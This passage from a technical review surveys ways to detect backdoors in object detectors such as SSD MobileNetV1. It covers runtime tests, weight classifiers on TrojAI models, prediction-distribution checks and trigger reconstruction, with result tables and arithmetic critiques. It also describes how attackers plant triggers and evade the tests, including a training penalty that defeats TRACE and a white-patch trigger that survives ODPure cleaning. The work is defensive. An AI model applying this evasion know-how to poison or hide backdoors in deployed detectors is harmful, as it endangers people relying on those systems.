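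| Disappearance | 0.35 | 88.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% |

For global misclassification, the accuracy was at most 83%, according to Liezenga and colleagues.

The numbers in each row of the table add up to 100%, but if 6.3% of the triggered images and 2.4% of the clean ones were wrong, the accuracy on equal numbers of both would be 95.7%, not 91.3%. Either the printed accuracy is too low, or the error rates are shares of all 1,000 images, in which case the test missed 12.6% of the triggered images and flagged 4.8% of the clean ones. The paper's definitions of both rates match the table headings, so the calculations below use the rates as printed, but the true error rates may be twice as high.

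Detector Cleanse would need changes for SSD MobileNetV1. The stock model's class scores do not add up to 1, so they have no entropy in the usual sense. Dividing them by their sum would make it possible to calculate an entropy, but the typical value of 0.51 would no longer apply. The test also needs a box to examine, and there is none over a person if the trigger hides them completely and the software drops all detections below a confidence of 0.3. The defender would have to run the test on the weaker candidates as well, which adds computation.

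### Changing the background and adding a stop sign

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called TRACE that handles hidden objects differently. Like Detector Cleanse, it needs only the detector's output, and it requires no training data. It combines two measurements.

The first relies on detectors using the scene as a clue to what an object is. A surfboard, for example, is easier to recognise on water than in an office. Zhang and colleagues cut out a dog, a person and a trigger that a backdoored detector reports as a person, and pasted each onto ten backgrounds. The detector's confidence varied widely for the dog and the real person but hardly changed for the trigger. They explain that the trigger appears in all kinds of scenes in the poisoned training data, always with the same label, so the detector learns to recognise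 it without using the scene.

TRACE blends faint background pictures over the whole frame instead of cutting out objects, which would take too long. It records how much the confidence for each object varies and treats an object with unusually steady confidence as suspect. Confidence is also steady for real stop signs, because they all look alike, so TRACE compares each object with a reference picture of its class and ignores objects that closely resemble the picture.

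This measurement can't find a trigger that hides an object, because there is no detection to measure. TRACE therefore pastes a small picture of a stop sign at many positions in the frame. In a clean frame, the detector finds the sign at nearly every position with similar confidence. Near a trigger that hides objects, the detector's confidence in the sign drops sharply. When the sign covers the trigger completely, that confidence recovers, and the hidden object may reappear. TRACE measures both the sudden changes in confidence and any new detections.

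The test combines the two measurements into one score:

T = s(V_sign) − s(V_background)

V_sign is the variance of the stop-sign measurements over all positions, V_background is the lowest variance of any object's confidence across the backgrounds, and s is the sigmoid function. A high score means that the sign's results vary a lot or that some object's confidence is unusually steady, and TRACE flags the frame if the score exceeds a threshold. The background term can only range from 0.50 to 0.56, because confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25 before the sigmoid is applied. If only this term reacts to a trigger, a small error in the threshold can change whether TRACE flags the frame.

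The table gives average ROC-AUC values for seven attacks, including the four from *BadDet* and one that plants the backdoor by changing only labels.

| Detector and dataset | TRACE | Detector Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, COCO | 0.900 | 0.657 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.849 | 0.633 |
| DETR, COCO | 0.824 | 0.635 |
| YOLOv5, VOC | 0.895 | 0.649 |
| DETR, VOC | 0.818 | 0.628 |
| YOLOv5, synthetic traffic signs | 0.914 | 0.651 |

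TRACE worked best on YOLOv5, the only single-shot detector in the test, which is weak evidence that it would also work well on SSD. It was weakest against the label-only attack, with a ROC-AUC of 0.817 on YOLOv5 and 0.750 on Faster R-CNN for COCO. The trigger in that attack is a combination of real objects, and the detector's confidence in them varies with the scene, as it does for any other object.

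Detector Cleanse did much worse here than in Chan and colleagues' own test. According to the supplementary material for *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, no official code was available, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it from Chan and colleagues' description. They also criticise it for using different criteria for different attacks, but the interval Chan and colleagues describe flags both high and low entropy, so the defender should not need to know which attack was used. The version of STRIP in the comparison blended images with random noise instead of other images, which may have weakened it. Zhang and colleagues' large lead over both older tests is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

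Zhang and colleagues also tested only attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time, because they considered an unsuccessful attack meaningless. A weaker but still dangerous backdoor may disturb the stop sign less. *BadDet+* excluded run-time tests such as TRACE from its evaluation, so it is also unclear how well TRACE would find a backdoor planted with that paper's training penalty.

An attacker who controls the training can prepare for the test. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty that makes triggered images respond to the changed backgrounds and stop signs in the same way as clean ones. The weight of the penalty determines how much the attacker gives up for this:

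| Attack | Penalty weight | ROC-AUC of TRACE | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.00001 | 0.942 | 97.5% |
| Generation | 0.0001 | 0.747 | 84.3% |
| Generation | 0.0005 | 0.620 | 73.3% |
| Disappearance | 0.00001 | 0.851 | 89.3% |
| Disappearance | 0.0001 | 0.576 | 75.2% |
| Disappearance | 0.0005 | 0.594 | 58.3% |

They regard this as a failure for the attacker because the success rate falls. That is hard to accept for disappearance attacks, because with the middle weight the backdoor still hid three in four objects and TRACE did little better than guessing.

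With SSD MobileNetV1, a defender would need to choose the added object carefully. The standard COCO model can detect stop signs, but the picture must be large enough for the model to find it reliably in a 300 × 300 image. A larger sign covers more real objects and locates a trigger less precisely. A detector retrained on a single class, such as hands, can't report stop signs, so the defender would need another object that the detector recognises with steady confidence. Hands vary too much in shape and colour to be an obvious choice.

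### False alarms around the clock

A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 864,000 frames a day. If Detector Cleanse flags 2.4% of clean frames, it raises about 20,700 false alarms a day, or about one every four seconds. If the true rate is 4.8%, the number doubles.

These false alarms would far outnumber the real ones. If a person with a trigger stood in view for 30 seconds a day, or 300 frames, the test would catch 281 of those frames at the rate reported for generation attacks. Only about one alarm in 75 would be real.

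The defender can require several flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. If errors in successive frames were independent, requiring three would reduce false alarms from 20,700 to about 12 a day. But successive frames from a fixed camera are nearly identical, so an object that causes one false alarm will often cause hundreds. A parked van with an unusual sticker could cause false alarms all afternoon. The defender could ignore the van after checking it once, but an attacker might then place the trigger on it.

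The published tests are also far too small to show that false alarms would be rare enough for use on a camera. For a camera that processes 864,000 frames a day, one false alarm a day means an error rate of one in 864,000. A detection method that raised no alarms on 500 clean images could still plausibly have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.6%, or about 5,200 alarms a day. A defender should measure the rate on several days of footage from the actual camera before relying on any threshold.

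### What a small device can afford

Each altered copy of a frame requires another pass through the detector. TRACE's recommended settings use 30 backgrounds and 50 images with added stop signs, so it needs 80 extra passes per frame. SSD MobileNetV1 uses 1.2 billion multiply-adds per pass, so the extra passes take 96 billion, nearly three times as many as one pass through the much larger SSD300 on VGG-16. Detector Cleanse makes 100 altered versions of each box, so a frame with seven boxes would take 700 passes if the program alters the boxes one at a time.

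Suppose a small device can run the detector 20 times a second and the camera feed uses half of those runs. The other ten runs a second are enough for TRACE to test one frame every eight seconds. That might catch a sticker on a parked car, but it could miss a person who walks through the picture in five seconds. The defender could send selected frames to a server instead, but this adds a delay, so the result may come too late for a car that has to brake.

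Sampling reduces the number of false alarms. Sampling one frame every eight seconds gives 10,800 frames a day, and a test that flags 2.4% of clean frames would raise about 260 false alarms. A guard could look at 260 images a day, but probably wouldn't keep checking them carefully for long.

### Cleaning the frame instead of flagging it

*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the trigger's effect and recover the correct detections, which an alarm alone cannot do. It makes 45 damaged copies of each frame by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths. An image generator then repairs each copy. It is meant to restore ordinary objects, which it has learned a great deal about, but not the trigger. The program runs the detector on all 45 repaired copies and groups the boxes that agree in class and position. It keeps only groups of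 at least ten boxes and reports the box with the highest confidence score in each.

The results depend strongly on the attack and the trigger. The table gives attack success rates on COCO before and after cleaning.

| Attack and detector | Chessboard: before | Chessboard: after | White patch: before | White patch: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, YOLOv5 | 99.8% | 0.0% | 88.2% | 57.0% |
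| Generation, Faster R-CNN | 95.4% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 51.2% |
| Misclassification, YOLOv5 | 94.6% | 1.5% | 95.0% | 62.3% |
| Misclassification, Faster R-CNN | 91.9% | 16.3% | 91.1% | 70.9% |
| Disappearance, YOLOv5 | 99.9% | 25.4% | 96.1% | 56.4% |
| Disappearance, Faster R-CNN | 81.7% | 28.0% | 86.6% | 38.5% |

A plain white patch has no fine detail for blur or noise to destroy, so more of it survives. Zeng and colleagues write that cleaning lowers the success rate of white triggers by more than 60%, but their results show reductions of 22% to 56%. An attacker who knows about the defence would choose the white patch, which takes no extra effort and, unlike the attack on TRACE, requires no control over training.

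Cleaning did little harm to accuracy with the chessboard trigger. On COCO, YOLOv5's mAP after cleaning was between 52.0% and 54.4%, close to that of the clean detectors. The repair step is essential, because 94.5% of attacks still succeeded when Zeng and colleagues left it out in a disappearance test on COCO.

Cleaning takes about 15 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card, nearly all of it for the image generator. Cleaning every frame from a camera that records 10 frames a second would take 150 such cards. One card could not keep up even if it cleaned only the flagged frames, because it can process 5,760 images a day and Detector Cleanse alone would wrongly flag about 20,700 a day. The method is more practical for stored images, such as when checking a few hundred frames from before an accident.

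## Testing a finished model from its weights and raw outputs

The tests in the previous section all need an image that contains the trigger, either in the training set or from the camera. A buyer with only a model file and some ordinary photos has no such image, but can still examine the model's weights, or run the model on the photos and study its predictions before non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes most of them. Both approaches assume that a backdoor leaves traces even when no trigger is present. To check this, researchers need many models known to be clean or backdoored. For object detectors, the main public collection comes from the American TrojAI programme.

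### The two TrojAI rounds on object detectors

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI in 2020 and ran it as a series of competitions. In each round, the standards institute NIST trained clean and backdoored models and gave the competing teams some of them, labeled as clean or backdoored. The teams then submitted detection programs, which NIST ran on models the teams had not seen. Rounds 10 (2022) and 13 (2023) covered object detectors, and a program had ten minutes per model.

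NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023), the catalogue record for the Round 10 training set, lists 144 models trained on COCO, half of them with a backdoor. All the models were SSD or Faster R-CNN detectors, and the triggers either changed an object's class or made objects disappear.

Round 13 was much more varied. According to NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, the round added the transformer-based DETR and replaced COCO with aerial photos and street scenes that had invented traffic signs pasted onto them. Triggers had four possible effects: misclassification, evasion (the object disappears), injection (the detector reports an object at the trigger) and localization (the object's box moves sideways, up or down by its own size). Some triggers worked only in the right colour, texture or shape, or on the right part of the object. NIST also put ineffective look-alikes into the images,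 even for clean models, so a model that had seen coloured polygons in training did not necessarily have a backdoor.

The published numbers of models for round 13 conflict. NIST lists 128 training models, half of them backdoored, and its description of the round adds 192 test models and 192 held back. Cheng and colleagues, who developed the scanner ODSCAN, write that the teams received 185 training models, 96 clean and 89 backdoored. Other papers count 121 training models. The numbers fit if seven backdoored models are missing from each set:

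| Set | Official number | Number used in papers | Clean | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 10, training | 144 | 144 | 72 | 72 |
| Round 10, test | – | 144 | 72 | 72 |
| Round 13, training | 128 | 121 | 64 | 57 |
| Round 13, test | 192 | 185 | 96 | 89 |

These rows add up to 304 clean and 290 backdoored models, the same totals that Cheng and colleagues give for the two rounds combined. The 185 models are therefore almost certainly the test set, which their paper mislabels as training data. The 694 models in the paper's abstract include another 100 that they trained themselves. It is unclear why the seven models are missing, but their backdoors may not have worked.

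The SSD models in both rounds used the VGG-16 backbone. NIST took the architecture from PyTorch's library, and Cheng and colleagues report 35 million parameters and 8,732 default boxes, which matches SSD300 on VGG-16. None of the TrojAI detectors has the same layers as SSD MobileNetV1.

### Training a classifier on weights

In weight analysis, the tester collects many clean and backdoored models, extracts features from each model's weights, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then estimates the probability that the suspect model has a backdoor, without needing to run that model on any images.

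An early example for object detectors is the method of Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*. Layers differ in size, so they first compress each of a model's last 30 layers to 2,000 numbers by random projection, which multiplies the weights by a random matrix. This gives every model a table of the same size, whatever its architecture. They reduce the 30 rows to ten with principal component analysis and then factorise the tables of all models jointly:

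X⁽ᵏ⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁾ · S⁽ᵏ⁾

Here X⁽ᵏ⁾ is the reduced table of model k. The factorisation estimates sources S⁽ᵏ⁾ that are statistically independent within each model but correspond across models. A⁽ᵏ⁾ describes how the sources mix to produce the table. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then classifies each model from its sources.

Hossain and Oates trained a random forest and a single decision tree on the 144 training models of round 10 and tested them on the 144 test models. The random forest had a ROC-AUC of 0.89, and the decision tree had 0.78.

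A simpler method did better. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, asked whether a linear formula could separate clean from backdoored weights. They train a separate classifier for each architecture. If all the models started from the same pretrained network, the program first subtracts that network's weights, so that only the changes remain. It then rescales the changes in each block of weights and keeps the 25 blocks that best separate the known models. Within those blocks, it gives every individual weight k a score:

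σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|

AUCₖ is the ROC-AUC that this one weight achieves by itself. A weight scores well if it is usually higher in backdoored models, or usually lower. The 1,000 best weights form a vector x, from which the program calculates the probability of a backdoor:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The known models determine w and b, because there is no theory of which weights a backdoor should change. In a set of image classifiers, the average size of the weights identified backdoored models no better than guessing, although Huster and colleagues point out that one might expect a backdoored model to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest given the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time.

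Models trained from scratch need another step, which is to sort the weights in each block by value. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so weight number 500 in one network may not have the same role in another. On small digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On models fine-tuned from the same network, sorting usually made the results slightly worse, because their neurons were already in the same order.

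### Good results in round 10, poor ones in round 13

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, collects results from several teams. The table also includes figures from Hossain and Oates and from Cheng and colleagues. All values are ROC-AUC.

| Method | Round 10 | Round 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (Huster and colleagues) | 0.96 | 0.52 |
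| Matrix factorisation (Hossain and Oates) | 0.89 | – |
| Histograms of weights and eigenvalues | 0.88 | – |
| Best weight analysis cited by Cheng and colleagues | – | 0.694 |
| Weight statistics, International Computer Science Institute | – | 0.75 |
| ODSCAN, which reconstructs the trigger | 0.951 | 0.926 |

The often-quoted 0.694 is no longer the best result for weight analysis in round 13. A classifier that uses many eigenvalues and simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean, norm and rank, reached 0.75. It took 34 hours for the whole round, while the same approach took less than an hour in each of the other rounds listed. A score of 0.75 is still too low to determine whether a single model is backdoored.

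The linear classifier scored 0.52, but its cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, was 1.14. That is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every model.

Huster and colleagues blame differences in distribution and triggers between the training and test models. In round 10, by contrast, all models shared one dataset and a small set of attacks, so what the classifier learned from the training models also applied to the test models.

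There were also fewer models to learn from. The percentages in Cheng and colleagues' results imply that the 121 training models comprised 47 SSD, 43 Faster R-CNN and 31 DETR models, compared with 72 for each architecture in round 10. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 models. By a rough calculation, if none of SSD's 35 million weights had anything to do with backdoors, a few hundred would still reach an AUC above 0.8 or below 0.2 by chance with 72 models. With 47 models, thousands would, so a program that keeps the 1,000 best-scoring weights could fill its list with weights that scored well by chance. Choosing the blocks first reduces this risk.

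Another explanation, from Cheng and colleagues, is that such large networks have plenty of spare capacity in which a backdoor can be hidden. Size alone can't explain the drop, because SSD and Faster R-CNN were about as large in round 10. But the task may have needed less of that capacity than in round 10, because recognising pasted traffic signs is much easier than recognising COCO's 80 classes.

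### Does spare capacity hide a backdoor?

NIST designed round 13 partly to answer this question. Reese and colleagues conclude that a network working at the limit of its capacity has little room for a backdoor, so the changes a backdoor makes to the weights stand out. In a large network with an easy task, those changes can spread over many weights that are barely needed. In one comparison with a fixed dataset and trigger type, backdoor detection became less accurate as the models grew. Reese and colleagues advise caution about this result because larger models also have more features, which require more training examples, and because different architectures are not strictly comparable.

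Their analysis of the submitted programs gives mixed support to the idea that easy tasks leave room for a backdoor. In round 13, programs correctly classified 73% of models with fewer than six object classes and 83% of the others. They also did worse on models with a high mAP on clean test images, as expected if the idea is right. In round 10, however, they did better on models with a higher mAP. Most of the programs in the round 13 analysis came from one team, apparently the one behind ODSCAN, so the round 13 results are weak evidence about weight analysis in particular.

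If the capacity argument holds, a backdoor would be easier to find in the stock SSD MobileNetV1 than in a copy retrained to detect only hands. The stock model has 6.8 million parameters, a fifth of SSD300's, and reaches an mAP of only about 20% on COCO, so it probably has little capacity to spare on that task. The hand detector has the same number of parameters and a much easier task. This is inference, since nobody has published such a test on this model.

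Among image classifiers, small networks such as MobileNet are not always easier to check. In round 11, Huster and colleagues reached a ROC-AUC of 0.96 on MobileNetV2, 0.98 on a vision transformer and 1.00 on ResNet-50, although MobileNetV2 is by far the smallest. With sorted weights, the scores were 0.94, 0.81 and 0.80 in the same order, putting MobileNetV2 first. Reese and colleagues report that two teams' programs were least accurate on MobileNetV2, classifying 77% and 67% of models correctly, compared with 88% and 95% for ResNet-50. The 0.96 is still a good sign that weight analysis can work on a MobileNet backbone if the reference models resemble the suspect one.

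An attacker who controls the training can also make the changes to the weights smaller. In round 10, the programs were right about only 68% of the models trained with the lowest learning rates, compared with 85% of the rest, probably because small steps leave the weights close to those of the pretrained network. Converting a model for phones can also make testing harder. Reese and colleagues warn that pruning, which removes weights, and quantization, which stores them less precisely, can hide the traces of a backdoor or produce similar ones in a clean model.

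One check in the final report can work without a collection of reference models. It uses the last layer of a classifier, where each class has its own row of weights. If a trigger turns any object into the target class, that class must respond to an unusually wide range of features, and its row tends to accumulate large positive weights. The tester sums the weights in each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme sum and its nearest neighbour by the range of all sums. For sums of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, the result is 1.8/2.0, or 0.9, which is suspicious.

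A tester could calculate the same sums for the class predictors of SSD MobileNetV1, but separately for each of its six feature maps. The check has no obvious use against a disappearance attack, which has no target class, and it can't work on a detector with only one class.

### Counting predictions before NMS

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, published in August 2026, presents DistScan, a test based on the observation that a clean detector's raw predictions roughly follow the class frequencies of its training data. If 30% of the annotated objects were people, about 30% of the raw predictions should be people. Backdoor training disturbs this balance, even on images without a trigger.

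The tester first runs the detector on a few hundred clean images. For a single-shot detector, these are ordinary full images. For Faster R-CNN, they are crops of single objects, ten per class, because its second stage learns from regions rather than whole scenes. The tester collects all predictions before NMS, discards those with a confidence below 0.0005 and counts the rest by class. Dividing by the total gives a distribution P, which the tester compares with the class frequencies of the training data, Q:

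JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2

DistScan compares the class distribution of a detector's raw predictions with that of its training data. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M). Here P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P·ln(P/M) over the classes. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the training data contained 50% people, 30% cars and 20% dogs, a detector whose raw predictions are 52%, 29% and 19% has a divergence of 0.0002. One with 70%, 18% and 12% has a divergence of 0.021, about a hundred times as much. DistScan flags the model if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

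The test's accuracy can depend heavily on the very low confidence limit. Most predictions above it are weak guesses, which probably depend more on how common a class was in training than on what the image shows. With Faster R-CNN and COCO, raising the limit from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced accuracy from 95% to 68%. YOLOv5 was much less sensitive to the limit.

The main experiment used 288 models. For each combination of two detectors and two datasets, the researchers trained 18 clean models and 18 backdoored models for each of three attacks. Two of the attacks come from *Detector Collapse*: SPONGE floods the output with false objects, and BLINDING suppresses all detections. The third, the global misclassification attack from *BadDet*, changes the class of every object. The table shows the ROC-AUC.

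| Attack | YOLOv5, VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPONGE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| BLINDING | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Global misclassification | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The average accuracy was 97%, but the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on these same models, so a buyer should expect somewhat lower accuracy. ROC-AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, still depends on which backdoors are in the test, and the researchers kept only very strong ones.

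Attacks on the whole scene are easy to see in this test because they change what the network learns about many boxes at once. SPONGE and BLINDING leave the annotations correct, but their extra loss changes the class scores of boxes all over each triggered image. Global misclassification changes the labels. If 30% of objects are people and the attacker relabels everything in a fifth of the images as "person", the share of people in the training labels rises to 44%. The backdoor evidently also changes some low-confidence predictions on clean images, although a perfectly learned one would affect only triggered images.

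A more selective attack changes the class distribution much less. If the attacker relabels 1% of all objects as people, the share of people rises from 30% to at most 31%. If the relabelled objects come from all the other classes in proportion, the divergence in the labels is about 180 times smaller than in the global attack. DistScan did less well in 18 new settings that added *BadDet*'s other three attacks and two more detectors, YOLOv8 and DETR, with a mean ROC-AUC of 0.87. The direction of the shift can still help distinguish between types of attack, because generation and misclassification attacks raised the share of the target class, while disappearance attacks lowered it.

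The paper also reports that its test did much better than two older ones, MIA and ODSCAN. MIA compares the two stages of Faster R-CNN, so it can't examine an SSD. Its ROC-AUC against SPONGE was 0.00, meaning it rated every backdoored model less suspicious than every clean one. Reversing the scores would have separated the two groups perfectly, so they reflected a real difference but in the wrong direction. ODSCAN classified only 50% of the models correctly in every setting, although its developers had reported at least 95% accuracy against global misclassification on other models.

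DistScan should take little time to run on SSD MobileNetV1, since 800 images take 40 seconds at 20 images a second. The stock model scores each class separately, so the tester would have to decide whether to count only the highest-scoring class for each of the 1,917 boxes or every score above the limit. The test is useless for the one-class hand detector, because all its predictions are hands whether or not it has a backdoor.

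The class frequencies may be unreliable if they come from the supplier. A dishonest supplier could count the falsified annotations instead of the true ones, or state frequencies that match the model's output. The buyer can count the public annotations if the model was trained on COCO, but would have to ask for the annotations and check a sample if the dataset is private.

### Who can run these tests

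| Test | Access to the suspect model | Reference models | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | All weights | About 50 clean and backdoored models of the same architecture | The shared pretrained network, if there is one |
| Matrix factorisation | Weights of the last 30 layers | 144 in the published test, of two architectures | None |
| Sums in the last layer | Weights of the last layer | None required, but they help to set the threshold | None |
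| DistScan | Predictions before NMS | Some clean models to set the threshold | A few hundred clean images and the class frequencies of the training data |

DistScan needs a model's raw predictions but not its weights. An online service that returns only final boxes is therefore not enough, and the tester needs either the model file or a supplier willing to expose the raw predictions. DistScan also needs no backdoored examples. The researchers tested setting its threshold using only clean models, which is much easier than guessing what an attacker might have done.

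Weight analysis requires that guess. TrojAI's public SSD models can't serve as references for the linear classifier because their layers don't match those of SSD MobileNetV1. Hossain and Oates's compression would make the tables the same size, but they did not test it on an architecture missing from the training set. A tester would therefore have to fine-tune about 25 clean and 25 backdoored copies from the suspect model's starting checkpoint, using similar data and as many kinds of trigger as possible. If each run takes three hours, training all 50 would take a little over six days on one graphics card. If the suspect model has been converted to run on a phone, the tester would also have to convert every copy the same way.

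This effort could be worthwhile for a company that checks dozens of versions of the same detector. It makes less sense for a buyer with one suspect file, because a buyer who has trustworthy data and a trustworthy checkpoint may be able to replace the suspect model with the first clean reference model.

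## Testing a finished model by reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for a small patch that makes the suspect model misbehave on many images. The tester then pastes the patch into new photos to see whether it works. Unlike weight analysis, this method does not need dozens of reference models, and it gives the buyer a patch to check instead of only a score. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions, especially as the models grew larger. It requires the model's weights and far more computing time than weight analysis, and it can miss triggers that differ from the kind the tester expected.

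### The search on an image classifier

The basic idea comes from Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for classifiers that give each image a single label. Suppose the tester wants to know whether some patch turns every dog into a cat. The program has to find a pattern p, which gives each pixel of the patch a colour, and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel of the photo x:

φ(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · p

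It applies a first guess to several dog photos, runs the classifier f, and adjusts m and p step by step to lower

L(f(φ(x)), cat) + β · Σm

The loss L falls as the classifier becomes more confident that the photo shows a cat. The second term adds up the mask over all pixels, which keeps the patch small, and β sets the balance between the two terms. At each step the program needs the model's weights to calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the total.

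A large enough patch will fool any classifier, since it can contain a picture of the target class, such as a cat. An unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. If most pairs of classes need a mask that adds up to about 300 pixels and one pair needs only 20, training has probably created a shortcut between those two classes. The tester doesn't know which pair to try, so the program has to search every ordered pair of victim and target class, which takes 90 searches for ten classes.

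### Why a detector is harder to search

Cheng and colleagues, who developed the scanner ODSCAN, count 90 classes in COCO, which gives 90 × 89 = 8,010 ordered pairs. Other researchers count 6,320 pairs, because COCO's class numbers run to 90 but only 80 are in use. If the search treats background as another class, to cover objects that disappear or appear from nothing, the count of 8,010 rises to 91 × 90 = 8,190. Neural Cleanse took Cheng and colleagues about 120 hours for each SSD trained on COCO, or roughly a minute per pair. The TrojAI competitions allowed ten minutes per model.

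The trigger's position also makes reconstruction harder, because a detector may respond to a patch on one object but not to the same patch on another. If the trigger shifts an object's box, the tester doesn't know where the box will go, and a 300 × 300 image contains about two billion possible rectangles.

The detector's last steps, the confidence filter and non-maximum suppression (NMS), also make the search harder because they either keep a box or delete it. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves the final list the same, which gives the optimisation no direction. The search therefore has to use the raw predictions, and SSD300 produces 8,732 of them per image.

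*Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows how averaging the loss over all the boxes near the victim object can fail. On a Faster R-CNN with a disappearance backdoor, the loss dropped below 0.1 even though the patch hid no objects. On a model with a misclassification backdoor, the loss stayed above 10 throughout the search.

To find the cause, the researchers pasted the real triggers into images and compared the predictions box by box. In one model, apparently an SSD, 84 boxes surrounded the victim object. The trigger gave about ten of them a high score for the target class and left the rest almost unchanged. In a model with a disappearance backdoor, 85% of the surrounding boxes were already classified as background without the trigger, and the trigger affected only the other 15%.

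A rough calculation shows how averaging the loss over boxes can mislead the search. Suppose the correct trigger flips ten of 84 boxes perfectly, while the other 74 keep a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for the target class, giving each a loss of 23. The average loss is about 20, compared with 23 without any trigger, so the correct trigger lowers the loss only slightly. For disappearance, suppose 83 boxes have a background probability of 0.99 and one still reports the object with a confidence of 0.9. The average loss is only 0.04, although the detector still finds the object.

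### Django's weighting of the boxes

Django gives most weight to the boxes that are closest to changing class. Its loss is

L = −Σ IoUₖ · G(pₖ) · ln pₖ

where pₖ is box k's probability for the target class and IoUₖ is its overlap with the victim object. G is a Gaussian bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (The published formula also raises pₖ to a power inside G.)

The search starts with μ = 0.1 and σ = 2. Such a wide curve is almost flat between 0 and 1, so all boxes have similar weights. The program then adjusts μ and σ together with the patch, and the curve becomes narrower and moves towards higher probabilities. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, for example, a box with a probability of 0.5 has 20 times the weight of one at 0.01, which the patch hardly affects, and about 13 times the weight of one at 0.95, which has already changed class. Focal loss instead favours the boxes that are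 furthest from the correct answer.

Django also reduces the number of victim-target class pairs it has to test. A backdoored model often gives the target class a slightly higher score on images of the victim class, even without the trigger. Django runs the model on clean photos of each class and notes the five highest-scoring classes for every predicted box. It keeps a pair if the second class appears often enough in the lists for the first. On COCO, this cut the average number of pairs from 6,320 to 93. Across all datasets, Django kept the true pair for more than 88% of backdoored models.

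Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 TrojAI models whose triggers changed an object's class or made it disappear. The table gives Django's ROC-AUC and that of Neural Cleanse when it used the same shorter list of pairs.

| Detector | Training images | Neural Cleanse | Django | Django's time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | COCO | 0.558 | 0.931 | 25 minutes |
| SSD | Synthetic traffic signs | 0.664 | 0.916 | 14 minutes |
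| SSD | Aerial photos | 0.688 | 1.000 | 11 minutes |
| Faster R-CNN | Synthetic traffic signs | 0.695 | 0.875 | 35 minutes |
| Faster R-CNN | Aerial photos | 0.563 | 0.916 | 24 minutes |
| DETR | Synthetic traffic signs | 0.531 | 0.916 | 4 minutes |

The result for SSD on COCO is the most reliable because it comes from 72 models. The published precision and recall imply that Django found 32 of the 36 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the 36 clean ones. The perfect score on aerial photos is less reliable because the two rows for these photos cover only 24 models in total. In smaller tests of other attacks, Django scored 0.80 for triggers that make an object appear and 0.90 for triggers made up of ordinary objects.

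The weighting and the shorter list both seem to matter, although the evidence is limited. In a test with eight models per architecture, the ROC-AUC for SSD fell from 1.00 to 0.75 without the Gaussian weighting. Without the shorter list, the search hit its one-hour limit and the score fell to 0.63. Even the complete version was too slow for NIST's ten-minute limit in round 13, except on DETR.

### One definition for every effect

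ODSCAN (2024) comes largely from the same team. It covers more effects than Django's main test because Cheng and colleagues first wrote a general definition of a detector backdoor:

(b_v, v) ∉ D(x ⊕ t)

(F(b_v, b_t), c) ∈ D(x ⊕ t)

Here D(x ⊕ t) is the list of final detections in image x after someone adds trigger t. The victim object has class v and box b_v, the trigger lies in box b_t, and c is the target class. According to the first line, the detector no longer reports the victim under its own class in its own place. According to the second, it reports an object of class c at a place given by the rule F. Different choices of v, c and F produce the known attacks:

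| Effect | Victim class | Target class | Place of the new box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Dog | Cat | On the dog |
| Disappearance | Dog | Background | No visible box |
| Generation | Background | Cat | On the trigger |
| Shifted box | Dog | Dog | Beside the dog |

ODSCAN treats a shifted box as two misclassifications. If the trigger shifts the box around a dog, the original box changes from "dog" to background, and a background box beside the dog changes to "dog". This works because the detector already has a candidate box almost everywhere. When Cheng and colleagues drew 100 random rectangles on an image, most had an IoU above 0.5 with one of the boxes predicted by a clean SSD300. ODSCAN can therefore search SSD300's 8,732 boxes instead of two billion rectangles. SSD MobileNetV1 has only 1,917 boxes and lacks SSD300's finest feature map, so its boxes would cover small areas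 less well.

### From thousands of pairs to one patch

ODSCAN starts by pasting random patches on or near objects of each class. It averages the class scores of the boxes over these objects and keeps the five pairs of victim and target class with the highest scores. In one backdoored model, horses with random patches scored second-highest for "bear", the attacker's target. In a test on 36 backdoored models, the true pair was among the top five for 35 models and among the top two for only 28. Keeping ten pairs instead of five brought no further gain.

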